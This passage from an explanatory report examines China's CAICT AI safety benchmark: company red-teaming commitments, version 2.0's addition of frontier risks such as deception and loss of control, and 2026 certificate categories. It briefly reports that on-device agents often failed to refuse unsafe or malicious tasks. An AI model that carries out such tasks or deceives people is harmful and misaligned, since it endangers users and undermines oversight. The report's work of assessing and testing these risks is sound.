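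Companies could publish their own results, and many have promised to test. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AIIA's safety commitments, which include red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. An expanded version, which CAICT announced in July 2025, commits companies to red-team their models before releasing or updating them and to tell the public about a model's limitations. It does not require outside testing or require companies to publish test results. That month, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices. CAICT's summary of these describes team structures, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency plans, but does not mention any company citing a CAICT result as proof. CAICT has said it will use testing to help put the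 commitments into practice.

### Frontier risks and the 2026 certificates

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds safety in industries such as energy and finance, agent safety, and frontier risks including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China called it the most comprehensive overhaul yet, but noted that the results CAICT published in 2025 had covered only hallucination and coding. Ding's original criticism was partly right, because CAICT had gone deeper into one subject while publishing no new benchmark results on topics such as appeals for power.

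CAICT's priorities may explain the order. Its November 2025 report ranked loss of control over a future, more general AI as a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. The risk of a coding model writing attack code already exists and is easier to measure.

The first results of 2026 cover agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The failure to refuse is the more worrying result for an assistant that can operate other apps, and a test of the agents' text alone would have missed it.

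It is unclear how soon CAICT will test for the other new risks. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of version 2.0. The method also has less standing than CAICT's ability tests. In January 2026, CAICT listed 20 key AI standards in preparation at the industry ministry's standards committee. The standard for testing large models' safety was the only one without a project number, and CAICT marked it as not yet formally proposed.

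The 2026 safety assessments, which CAICT planned to run in June and July, bring certificates into this work. ChinAI listed five categories and picked out a test from each:

- the safety of AI itself, including coding models
- AI platforms, including the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- AI applications, including smartphones with AI functions
- AI used for safety and security work, including tests of how far agents can automate it
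- AI infrastructure, including an "AI coding autonomy rate"

The last two tests appear to measure ability, at least in part. As with 360's Tulongfeng, a pass for automating security work would not show that the agent itself is safe. The "autonomy rate" sounds like it measures how much coding an AI can do alone, which could be a selling point or a risk. So even when an assessment has "safety" in its title, a buyer would need to know which of its tests a product passed.

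Some results may already be public. Qingteng's pass for agent security in June and Unisound's for enterprise agents in July fit the new round's subject and timetable, though this does not prove that they came from it. CAICT has promised to publicise results but not to name the products that fail, and certificates name only products that passed. If CAICT anonymises the rest, as it has usually done with the benchmark, readers will again be unable to tell which products failed.

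The connection to the Trustworthy AI programme is also loose. Of the five tests Ding picked out, only the one for development platforms has "trustworthiness" in its name, so a buyer has to check each certificate for the 可信AI label.
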